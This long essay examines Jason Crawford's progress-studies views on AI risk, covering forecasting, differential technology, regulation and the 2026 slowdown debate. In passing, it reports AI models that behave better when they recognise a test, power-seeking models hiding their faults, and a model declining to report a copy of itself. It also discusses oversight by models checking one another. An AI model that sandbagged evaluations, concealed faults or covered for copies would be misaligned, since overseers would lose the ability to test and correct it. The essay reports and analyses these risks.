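There are good reasons to distrust the exact figures. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quoted its finding that 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The strongest reason is that when the institute surveyed the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when it asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" than when it asked for percentages.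 An employee guessed that the effect would be smaller among tournament participants because they had thought about the subject before. If it is even a thousandth as large for them, Crawford's refusal to give a number looks sensible.

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely and experts 8.6 percent. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent. Both groups had been too optimistic about green technology, however, and overall they were about equally accurate. People who did well on these short-range questions were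 about as worried about extinction as people who did badly.

These errors undermine the superforecasters' low estimate of AI risk, because it rested partly on AI arriving late, but they do not show that the experts were right about what powerful AI would do. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends, which gives some support to Collier's confidence that people can reason a few years ahead from present systems. But there is no trend in extinctions to extend, so Crawford's doubts still apply to forecasts of extinction. The next questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters thought this 1 percent likely and experts 9 percent.

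In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) explains why the last step is so hard to argue. If a person can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it doesn't take a superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning would also lead people to prevent the disaster, and careful people hesitate to publish instructions for causing one. Nielsen suspects that many economists dismiss the danger because, unlike physicists and chemists, they have little sense of what remains undiscovered in nature. Without modern physics, for example, it would seem absurd that two inert lumps of metal, each light enough to carry, could destroy a city when brought together in the right way. These points may all be true, but someone could make them about any undiscovered danger, so they aren't evidence for this one, even if they explain why evidence is lacking.

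### Steering technology

Longtermists have often preferred changing the order in which technologies arrive to stopping any of them. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), named this approach differential technological development. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He was pessimistic about bans because somebody will probably develop any technology that is profitable and needs no rare materials or huge factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach could be fatal with self-replicating nanobots. Governments and funders might still get the defences built first, for example by promoting vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying the spread of biological weapons.

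Bostrom, who named the strategy, included superintelligence in his list of technologies to promote. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would shorten the time between the first dangerous nanobots and a defence against them. Many of his readers now want to slow superintelligence more than any other technology. Collier found Bostrom's choice "kind of wild to read now", and Crawford took it as an example of how hard the future is to predict.

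Crawford thinks steering is possible and agrees that there is "not a single dial of progress", but he wants to know how anyone can tell in advance which technologies will do more good than harm, and which programmes will promote the beneficial ones. He heard far more abstract advocacy of steering than analysis of particular fields. Without that analysis, he said, the idea "quickly slides into generic calls to slow, pause, or halt progress", which he thought was happening with AI.

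Collier answered with the projects of the biologist Kevin Esvelt, few of which involve regulation. They include security protocols to stop machines that make DNA to order from printing a deadly virus, observatories to look for new viruses in wastewater, and ultraviolet light to kill microbes in the air. In AI, she pointed to better safety evaluations and to methods for getting useful work out of systems that might be dangerous. Crawford welcomed all of this. He likened METR, which evaluates AI models, to Underwriters Laboratories, whose engineers spent years devising tests for electrical parts and building materials. In his view, those engineers made the great reduction in fires possible.

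The two sides can support ultraviolet light for different reasons. Effective altruists want it as a defence against engineered pandemics. Collier once told friends that progress advocates might fund a study of it because ordinary colds and flu reduce productivity so much, and about two days later Crawford tweeted the same thing.

These examples are a good answer to Crawford for biology, where researchers know roughly what an attack would look like, but the case is harder to make for AI. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) describes well-informed people who call a brain-computer interface "obviously" defensive, because it could help humans keep up with AI, and others who call it "obviously" offensive, because a government could use it to control them. A missile shield protects the country that owns it but may also tempt that country to strike first, and even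 a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side.

Nielsen has also argued that some alignment work has plausibly sped up superintelligence. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably, for example, also makes it easier to sell. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could also do enormous harm if it served a dictator or a doomsday cult. Both points complicate the position of longtermists who, in 2021, wanted to fund alignment because they thought it was the obvious thing to accelerate.

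Nielsen is more hopeful than Bostrom about bans. He compares them to locks on a house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Opponents of nuclear power never stopped it altogether, but they seem to have prevented or long delayed some kinds of reactor by making them too expensive to develop. The same history gives Crawford reason to worry. Collier considers the overregulation of American nuclear power a terrible mistake and concedes that people who raise the alarm about a real risk cannot easily control how strongly the public responds. She could imagine it happening again with AI.

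Markets already steer some technologies towards safety. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Nielsen calls this a "safety loop". It works when customers suffer the harm immediately and can see its cause, but works badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or borne by other people. A chatbot that gives wrong answers will lose customers, but one that helps a user make a pathogen may not, because the victims are strangers.

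Nielsen connects this to the slowdown that inspired progress studies. After the damage done by leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs, rich countries built institutions to catch such harms earlier. He thinks it plausible that these institutions contributed to slower growth after about 1970, an idea he partly credits to Patrick Collison. If so, rich countries gave up some growth in exchange for safety, though Nielsen doesn't estimate how much.

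Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has tried to give both camps a common programme. He is enthusiastic about technology in general but fears that superintelligent AI, if built in the wrong way, could bring doom or permanently disempower humanity. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls his philosophy "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The name plays on effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible and opposes most restraint. Buterin also wants to accelerate technology, but he favours technologies that help people defend themselves. He wants these defences to be decentralised and democratic so that they do not put everyone at the mercy of whoever runs them. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to pursue vigorously included surveillance, which would be hard to reconcile with that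 condition.

Matt Clifford, who co-led the first AI Safety Summit, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism. Entrepreneur First, the startup incubator he co-founded, launched a programme inspired by it. In his notes on Buterin's original essay, Nielsen found it more sensible than e/acc or AI doomerism. But he complained that Buterin said maximising profit would not always direct investment well without specifying what changes to the market were needed. Defensive acceleration also gives little guidance on what to do if a dangerous technology is arriving faster than any defence, which people who want to pause AI believe is happening.

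### Whose welfare counts

In the same dialogue, Crawford said that he was neither a utilitarian nor an altruist. He rejects any universal measure of value that everyone ought to maximise. He thinks that each person has their own values, but that human nature gives people many in common, such as life, health and happiness, and that cooperation and trade let everyone gain. He calls this enlightened egoism. Peter Singer argued that if you would save a child drowning in front of you, you should make similar sacrifices for poor people far away. Crawford agrees that you would be "kind of a monster" to let the child drown, but he doesn't think the same of someone who declines to make sacrifices for poor people far away. He wants progress because he wants to live in a world that has it, and wants the same for everyone he cares about, now or in the future.

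His view of merely possible people follows from this. In comments on the EA Forum, Crawford said that nothing can be preferable unless it is preferable to someone. He would encourage people to have children if they want them and can afford them, because he thinks parenthood is great, but not because a world with more people is better. He was more sympathetic to a utilitarianism that counts only existing people, and wondered whether this was the real source of his disagreement with the longtermists. He wrote that it might explain why he leaned towards speed, and that he might change his mind if people were already immortal and had time to wait.

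A commenter asked Crawford to suppose that China is about to deploy an AI that is equally likely to kill everyone or to create a vast and flourishing future. The United States can prevent this with a safe AI that would block all other advanced AI and leave life only moderately better than today. Crawford thought the scenario implausible and the choice very tough, but said he would weigh the value of progress against the value of survival without counting people. His rule is that value must be value to somebody. Most people who would benefit from the long-run future do not exist yet, so in his ethics that future matters only as far as people now alive care about it. Many do, including Crawford, but their concern is a less secure basis for protecting the future than longtermists want.

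Collier described herself as an altruist and close enough to a utilitarian. Her values make her cautious about spending on growth as well as on technology's dangers. She reckons that about one life is lost for every $3,000 diverted from GiveWell's top charities, so Coefficient Giving's $120 million growth fund has to do more good than saving 40,000 lives. She thinks the bet on progress will probably benefit future people, but she doesn't take it lightly, because some of the poorest people now alive lose out as a result.

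Collier doesn't need to be a longtermist to worry about AI. In a world of eight billion people, even the 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100 that the tournament's superforecasters gave amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and the experts' 3 percent amounts to 240 million, without counting anyone's descendants. An egoist has reason to worry too, since extinction would kill him and everyone he loves. But Crawford's ethics do affect how long he would be willing to wait for safety, because the value of a delay depends heavily on how much weight one gives to the distant future.

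### Fragile or hard to stop

Crawford thinks the two movements also see progress differently. In his view, effective altruists consider it almost unstoppable, so that even their strongest opposition might gain them a decade or two in which to prevent extinction. Progress advocates consider it fragile, because most inventive periods in history were short and the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going. He therefore worries about public opinion, which he rarely hears effective altruists discuss. He did not think a mob set fire to a driverless Waymo car in San Francisco merely because the two sides had failed to "coordinate".

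Collier doubted that public confidence drives progress in the way he suggests. Electrification, cars, plastics and radio mostly arrived between the 1880s and the 1930s, when many people were frightened by how quickly their lives were changing. The optimism of the 1950s, which progress advocates often admire, may have come from stability. If so, some public fear is a normal effect of rapid progress, and winning people over to technology may not be enough to revive rapid progress.

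Crawford's description of the two sides does not fit the debate over AI. Cowen, a founder of progress studies, wrote that we had already taken the plunge. Alexander, who put the chance of extinction at one in three, joked that America had designed its society "for excellence at strangling innovation" and now faced a problem that only obstructionists and overactive regulators could solve.

If AI is hard to stop, a pause will do little to slow progress or improve safety. If AI is as fragile as Crawford thinks progress generally is, a pause is more likely to work, but also more dangerous, because it could last long after the reasons for it had gone. Anyone who proposes a pause to him therefore needs to explain how it would end.

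## What Crawford and the Roots of Progress Institute propose for AI

Crawford has written about AI risk since at least 2023, but as an individual. The institute he founded appears to have no formal position on the subject, and it influences AI mostly through the people it supports. According to his blog, The Roots of Progress (2026), 74 writers had joined the institute's fellowship by the end of 2025. One of them, Dean Ball, helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Speakers at the institute's 2025 conference included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science policy office. In August 2026, the institute announced another 41 fellows in its newsletter, also called The Roots of Progress, which has a section of essays titled "Intelligence Age".

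In November 2025, Crawford appeared on the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad* panel at Harvard with speakers from the AI Now Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The organisers named three schools of thought: accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics. That left Crawford to represent the accelerationists, although he had publicly criticised their best-known group two years earlier.

### Why he rejected effective accelerationism

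Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began among pseudonymous Twitter users, according to a guest essay in the Daily Maverick. The most famous was "Beff Jezos", whose real name is Guillaume Verdon. He has since debated Buterin about whether anyone can steer acceleration, on the a16z crypto podcast episode *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. In December 2022 another founder wrote that humanity solves its problems by growing out of them, and rarely by retreating.

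Crawford replied in a 2023 post, *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*. He loved e/acc's boldness but found little in it beyond "memes and vibes". He argued that people who want an abundant future have to answer hard questions about risk and governance, partly because a public already afraid of technology will never accept a cavalier approach. He opened the post with sharp remarks about effective altruism, then added a note that he was not arguing against worrying about existential risk. His alternative was solutionism, the view that "problems are real but we can solve them".

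Crawford was a little unfair to fault e/acc for lacking principles, because it did have written ones. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post, quotes several. According to these principles, higher forms of intelligence will win out because they are better at finding and using resources, and it is "anthropocentric" to focus only on enhancing humans. Crawford has more reason to object to the content of these principles, since his own philosophy is techno-humanism. The institute's page for *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* defines this as the view that science, technology and industry are good because they promote human well-being. If machines flourished and people died out, a techno-humanist would have to call that a failure, but someone who values intelligence wherever it appears might not.

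In other posts that year, Crawford discussed different kinds of AI risk and whether almost any goal would lead an AI to seek power. Power-seeking is especially important for solutionism because developers can study and fix a model that merely makes mistakes, but a model that seeks power has a reason to hide its faults.

### Safety as engineering

Crawford develops solutionism in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, part of the manifesto's fifth chapter. He wants people to investigate at the first hint of a problem, and accepts that solutions can be laws or changes in customs as well as inventions. He regards safety as part of progress. He admits that drugs would reach patients sooner if nobody tested them, but says this would not be progress if the drugs poisoned people.

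His main example is Underwriters Laboratories, to which he had already compared the AI evaluator METR. In the early 1890s, American fire insurers were losing money on buildings they had thought safe. The cause was shoddy electrical equipment, though some suspected arson. The insurers sponsored a laboratory whose engineers bent and stretched wires, soaked them in water to check for leaking current, and imitated the mistakes of careless users. One toaster, meant to sell for ten cents, was in flames within six minutes. The engineers also bought goods on the open market instead of relying on samples from manufacturers. By 1923 they had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance.

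Before such laboratories existed, according to a history Crawford quotes, "the conflagrations themselves were the sole laboratories for severe tests". Engineers can cause small failures in a laboratory to prevent large ones, so solutionism doesn't require people to wait for disasters to learn from them.

Crawford's other examples give government a larger role. In 1954 the engineer Eugene Houdry demonstrated a device that used catalysts to clean exhaust gases. But car companies began intensive research only after clean-air laws in the 1960s required drastic cuts in emissions, and catalytic converters did not become standard until 1975. By the early 1980s emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were 96 percent below their 1960s levels. Similarly, a 1938 law required companies to test drugs for safety before selling them. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then spent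 two decades working out how many animals to use, of which species and for how long. Crawford concludes that requiring tests by law does not establish how to do them. The same applies to AI, but in the case of drugs the regulator's own scientists solved the problem.

Crawford also praises the voluntary moratorium that biologists called for in the 1970s, after they had learned to combine DNA from different organisms and realised that they might create dangerous pathogens. It paused certain experiments until experts could meet. At Asilomar in California in 1975, the experts agreed on levels of risk and safety procedures for each, which became the basis of official guidelines. The pause covered only those experiments and had a clear end, so it avoided the danger Crawford sees in a general halt.

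In January 2026 Crawford wrote about fire again in *No silver bullet*, an essay on his blog. He argues that cities stopped burning down because people combined many partial defences. Telegraphs and automatic alarms mattered because a fire grows exponentially, so every minute saved makes it easier to put out. Electric light replaced open flames, and building with brick and concrete removed fuel. He considers removing fuel more robust than trying to prevent every spark. He expects AI safety to come from similar layers of defence, and complains that some AI safety researchers reject any measure that would not hold against the most powerful AI imaginable.

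Crawford fairly presents those researchers' reasons, which are that half-measures can create false confidence and that a disaster may be too severe for anyone to learn from it. He still thinks every increment of security is worth having. He is right as long as the defences fail for different reasons. A fire sprinkler works even if the alarm is broken, but an AI system that could outwit its developers might defeat several safeguards by the same means.

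### What he would and would not regulate

In his 2024 dialogue with Collier, Crawford wanted models to be tested thoroughly before release and monitored afterwards. He supported plans like responsible scaling policies, in which companies commit to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. He also wanted to harden society against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not they involve AI.

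Crawford opposed new government agencies to regulate AI, especially any that would have to approve systems before release and saw its job as making sure they were "proven safe". He also rejected licences for AI chips, computing clusters and training runs. He thought enforcing them worldwide would take a "draconian global tracking regime".

*A playbook for the next century of progress*, the manifesto's eleventh and last chapter, gives Crawford's reasons for distrusting approval agencies. It proposes reforming regulation, research institutions and culture, so AI safety isn't one of its main causes, but its account of regulators explains his 2024 list. Crawford argues that rules get steadily stricter because people blame regulators for accidents and never for the benefits they prevent. Omegaven, a nutritional fluid that helps prevent liver disease in infants, took fourteen years to get FDA approval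 despite early evidence that it was dramatically effective. Crawford estimates that hundreds to thousands of babies died in the meantime. The reactor company NuScale spent over half a billion dollars on its application to the American nuclear regulator.

This is persuasive about regulators, but developers have skewed incentives too. An AI company earns money by releasing a model and would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. Underwriters Laboratories avoided this problem because the insurers who sponsored its tests also paid for fire damage. AI has no obvious equivalent, since no insurer could cover the losses if civilisation ended. Crawford's 2024 list leaves open who would intervene if a company found a serious danger in its own model and released it anyway.

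In the playbook chapter, Crawford prefers rules that set a result, such as a limit on carbon monoxide from cars, to rules that prescribe a process, such as the American environmental impact statement, which now runs to several hundred pages and takes almost five years. He also cites a proposal to approve building projects by default within about 90 days and then audit them for compliance with the law. A government could treat AI the same way, by setting standards and inspecting companies without approving each model. But nobody has a test for whether a model will deceive its users that is as reliable as measuring carbon monoxide at a tailpipe. An audit after release would also come too late if the release itself caused a disaster.

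### Humans as managers

Crawford finished serialising the manifesto in October 2025, according to the newsletter's *Manifesto* section, and expects the revised book to appear in early 2027. In the seventh chapter, according to Freethink's *Jason Crawford* page, he argues that belief in the next solution is justified because humans are problem-solving animals.

He applies this to AI in the eighth chapter, published as *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025). He predicts that if developers run out of training text, they will find more or build models that need less, and that if they run short of energy, they will design more efficient chips. He may well be right, but the ability to solve problems does not guarantee that people will solve them in a safe order. Developers could make AI more capable before anyone learns to control it.

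Crawford thinks AI could begin a fourth age of humanity, after the stone, agricultural and industrial ages. As AI takes over tasks, he expects people to "step up a level, into management". A programmer would lead a team of virtual programmers, and a writer would edit virtual journalists. Once AI could do those management jobs too, humans would act as a board of directors for the world economy, setting goals and judging whether AI was meeting them.

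He attaches conditions to this. People must question the advice they get, audit AIs that act on their own and replace those that perform badly. AI agents should be able to report dangerous instructions from a human or another AI. The paper *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that AI work may become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. He takes this warning seriously, and answers that AIs can check one another cheaply. For example, one can write code and another can test it. This requires several different models, since a model might decline to report a copy of itself.

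Crawford's own figures show how much depends on those automated checks. He imagines 100 AI assistants for every person. He assumes that a human brain is equivalent to about one petaflop per second of computing (a thousand trillion operations per second) and that the stock of Nvidia chips keeps doubling every ten months. On those assumptions, the United States would have 100 assistants per person around 2037. Working around the clock, one person's assistants would do 2,400 hours of work a day. A person who supervised them for eight hours a day could spend 12 seconds on each hour of their work.

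Crawford has already met the problem on a small scale. In *As we may vibe*, a March 2026 post, he described building apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When he ran three or four agents at once, reviewing their work and setting priorities took all his attention. He also discovered that Claude was not writing automated tests, a practice he called very basic. He could correct this because he had worked in the technology industry for almost twenty years, and he doubted that people without such experience could build a complex app. A board of directors in his sense would need people who could notice such omissions, or AIs it could trust to notice them. Using different models helps only if they don't share the same faults, and companies that train on similar text with similar methods may well produce models with the same faults.

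### When the model recognises the test

Crawford's case for testing faces a difficulty that Underwriters Laboratories didn't have with household appliances, because an AI model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. In a February 2026 digest of links, Crawford (2026) quoted Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluator Apollo Research had examined the model for signs of misalignment and found no egregious cases, but the model often said that it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment.

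Its decision shows that tests of a model can be inconclusive, not that Claude Opus 4.6 was dangerous. Crawford's rule that companies should test before release needs a further rule for such results. An approval agency that demanded proof of safety would block the model, and a company under commercial pressure would be tempted to release it. Crawford has explained why he fears that an agency would wrongly block a model, but has said less about the risk that a company would wrongly release one.

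In the same digest, Crawford reprinted without comment a long warning from Chris Painter, who works on preparing for advanced AI. Painter wrote that models were outgrowing the tests for dangerous abilities and that better tests took much more time and money. He added that a company that stopped on its own might lose to a less careful rival, so stopping might achieve little unless government stepped in or nearly every company did the same. His warning is a serious objection to relying on voluntary policies.

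*The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic, suggested that failures of powerful AI might look more like industrial accidents than like the classic fear of a system relentlessly pursuing the wrong goal. Crawford agreed that people had underrated accidents, but doubted that the finding would last. The more coherent developers make AI, he wrote, "the more it will be able to optimize the wrong goal". He considered classic misalignment no less worrying than before. This matters for his model of safety, which is fire prevention, because a system pursuing its own goal might resist investigation in a way that an accident doesn't.

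Another essay on The Roots of Progress, *How to tame a complex system*, gives Crawford's best reply to the claim that nobody can control what they cannot predict. Engineers cannot predict the next flood, he points out, but they can find out how high a once-in-a-century flood rises and build the levee higher. They need to know only how much the system varies, which they learn from a long record of survivable floods. Superintelligent AI has no such record, and tests of weaker models are a poor substitute if the models behave differently when they recognise a test.

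### The slowdown debate of 2026

The argument over slowing AI became much more prominent during 2026, with a proposal called *AI 2040: Plan A*, a letter from AI laboratory staff in July and further calls to slow down in September. Cowen, who had urged Americans in 2023 to go ahead with AI, signed a statement titled *We Must Act Now*. His signature alone is weak evidence of how far his views have changed, since people often sign joint statements without agreeing with every line.

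Crawford said less about slowing AI, at least in his newsletter. None of the posts that The Roots of Progress listed from April to early September 2026 had a title about it. The closest was a May post called *What is happening in the world*, whose subtitle mentioned AI, stagnation and populism. In July he wrote about the 250th anniversary of American independence. The institute scheduled its third Progress Conference during the debate, for 8 to 11 October in Berkeley, to connect people in the movement. None of this shows that he or the institute supported or opposed a slowdown.

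Crawford ended an earlier essay on Underwriters Laboratories and drug testing by telling researchers at the frontier that they see dangers before anyone else and that "it is up to you to judge when it is ready". By that standard, a warning from people who build AI deserves particular weight, much as the biologists' warning did before Asilomar.

The biologists, however, could pause by agreement among themselves. AI companies have far more money at stake and have rivals in other countries, so a lasting slowdown would probably need governments to check that nobody was secretly training a more powerful model. The most obvious check is to monitor large computing clusters and training runs, which comes close to the tracking Crawford rejected in 2024. He could support a short voluntary pause by companies without changing his position, but to support an enforced international one, he would have to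 accept some of that surveillance or find another way to detect violations.
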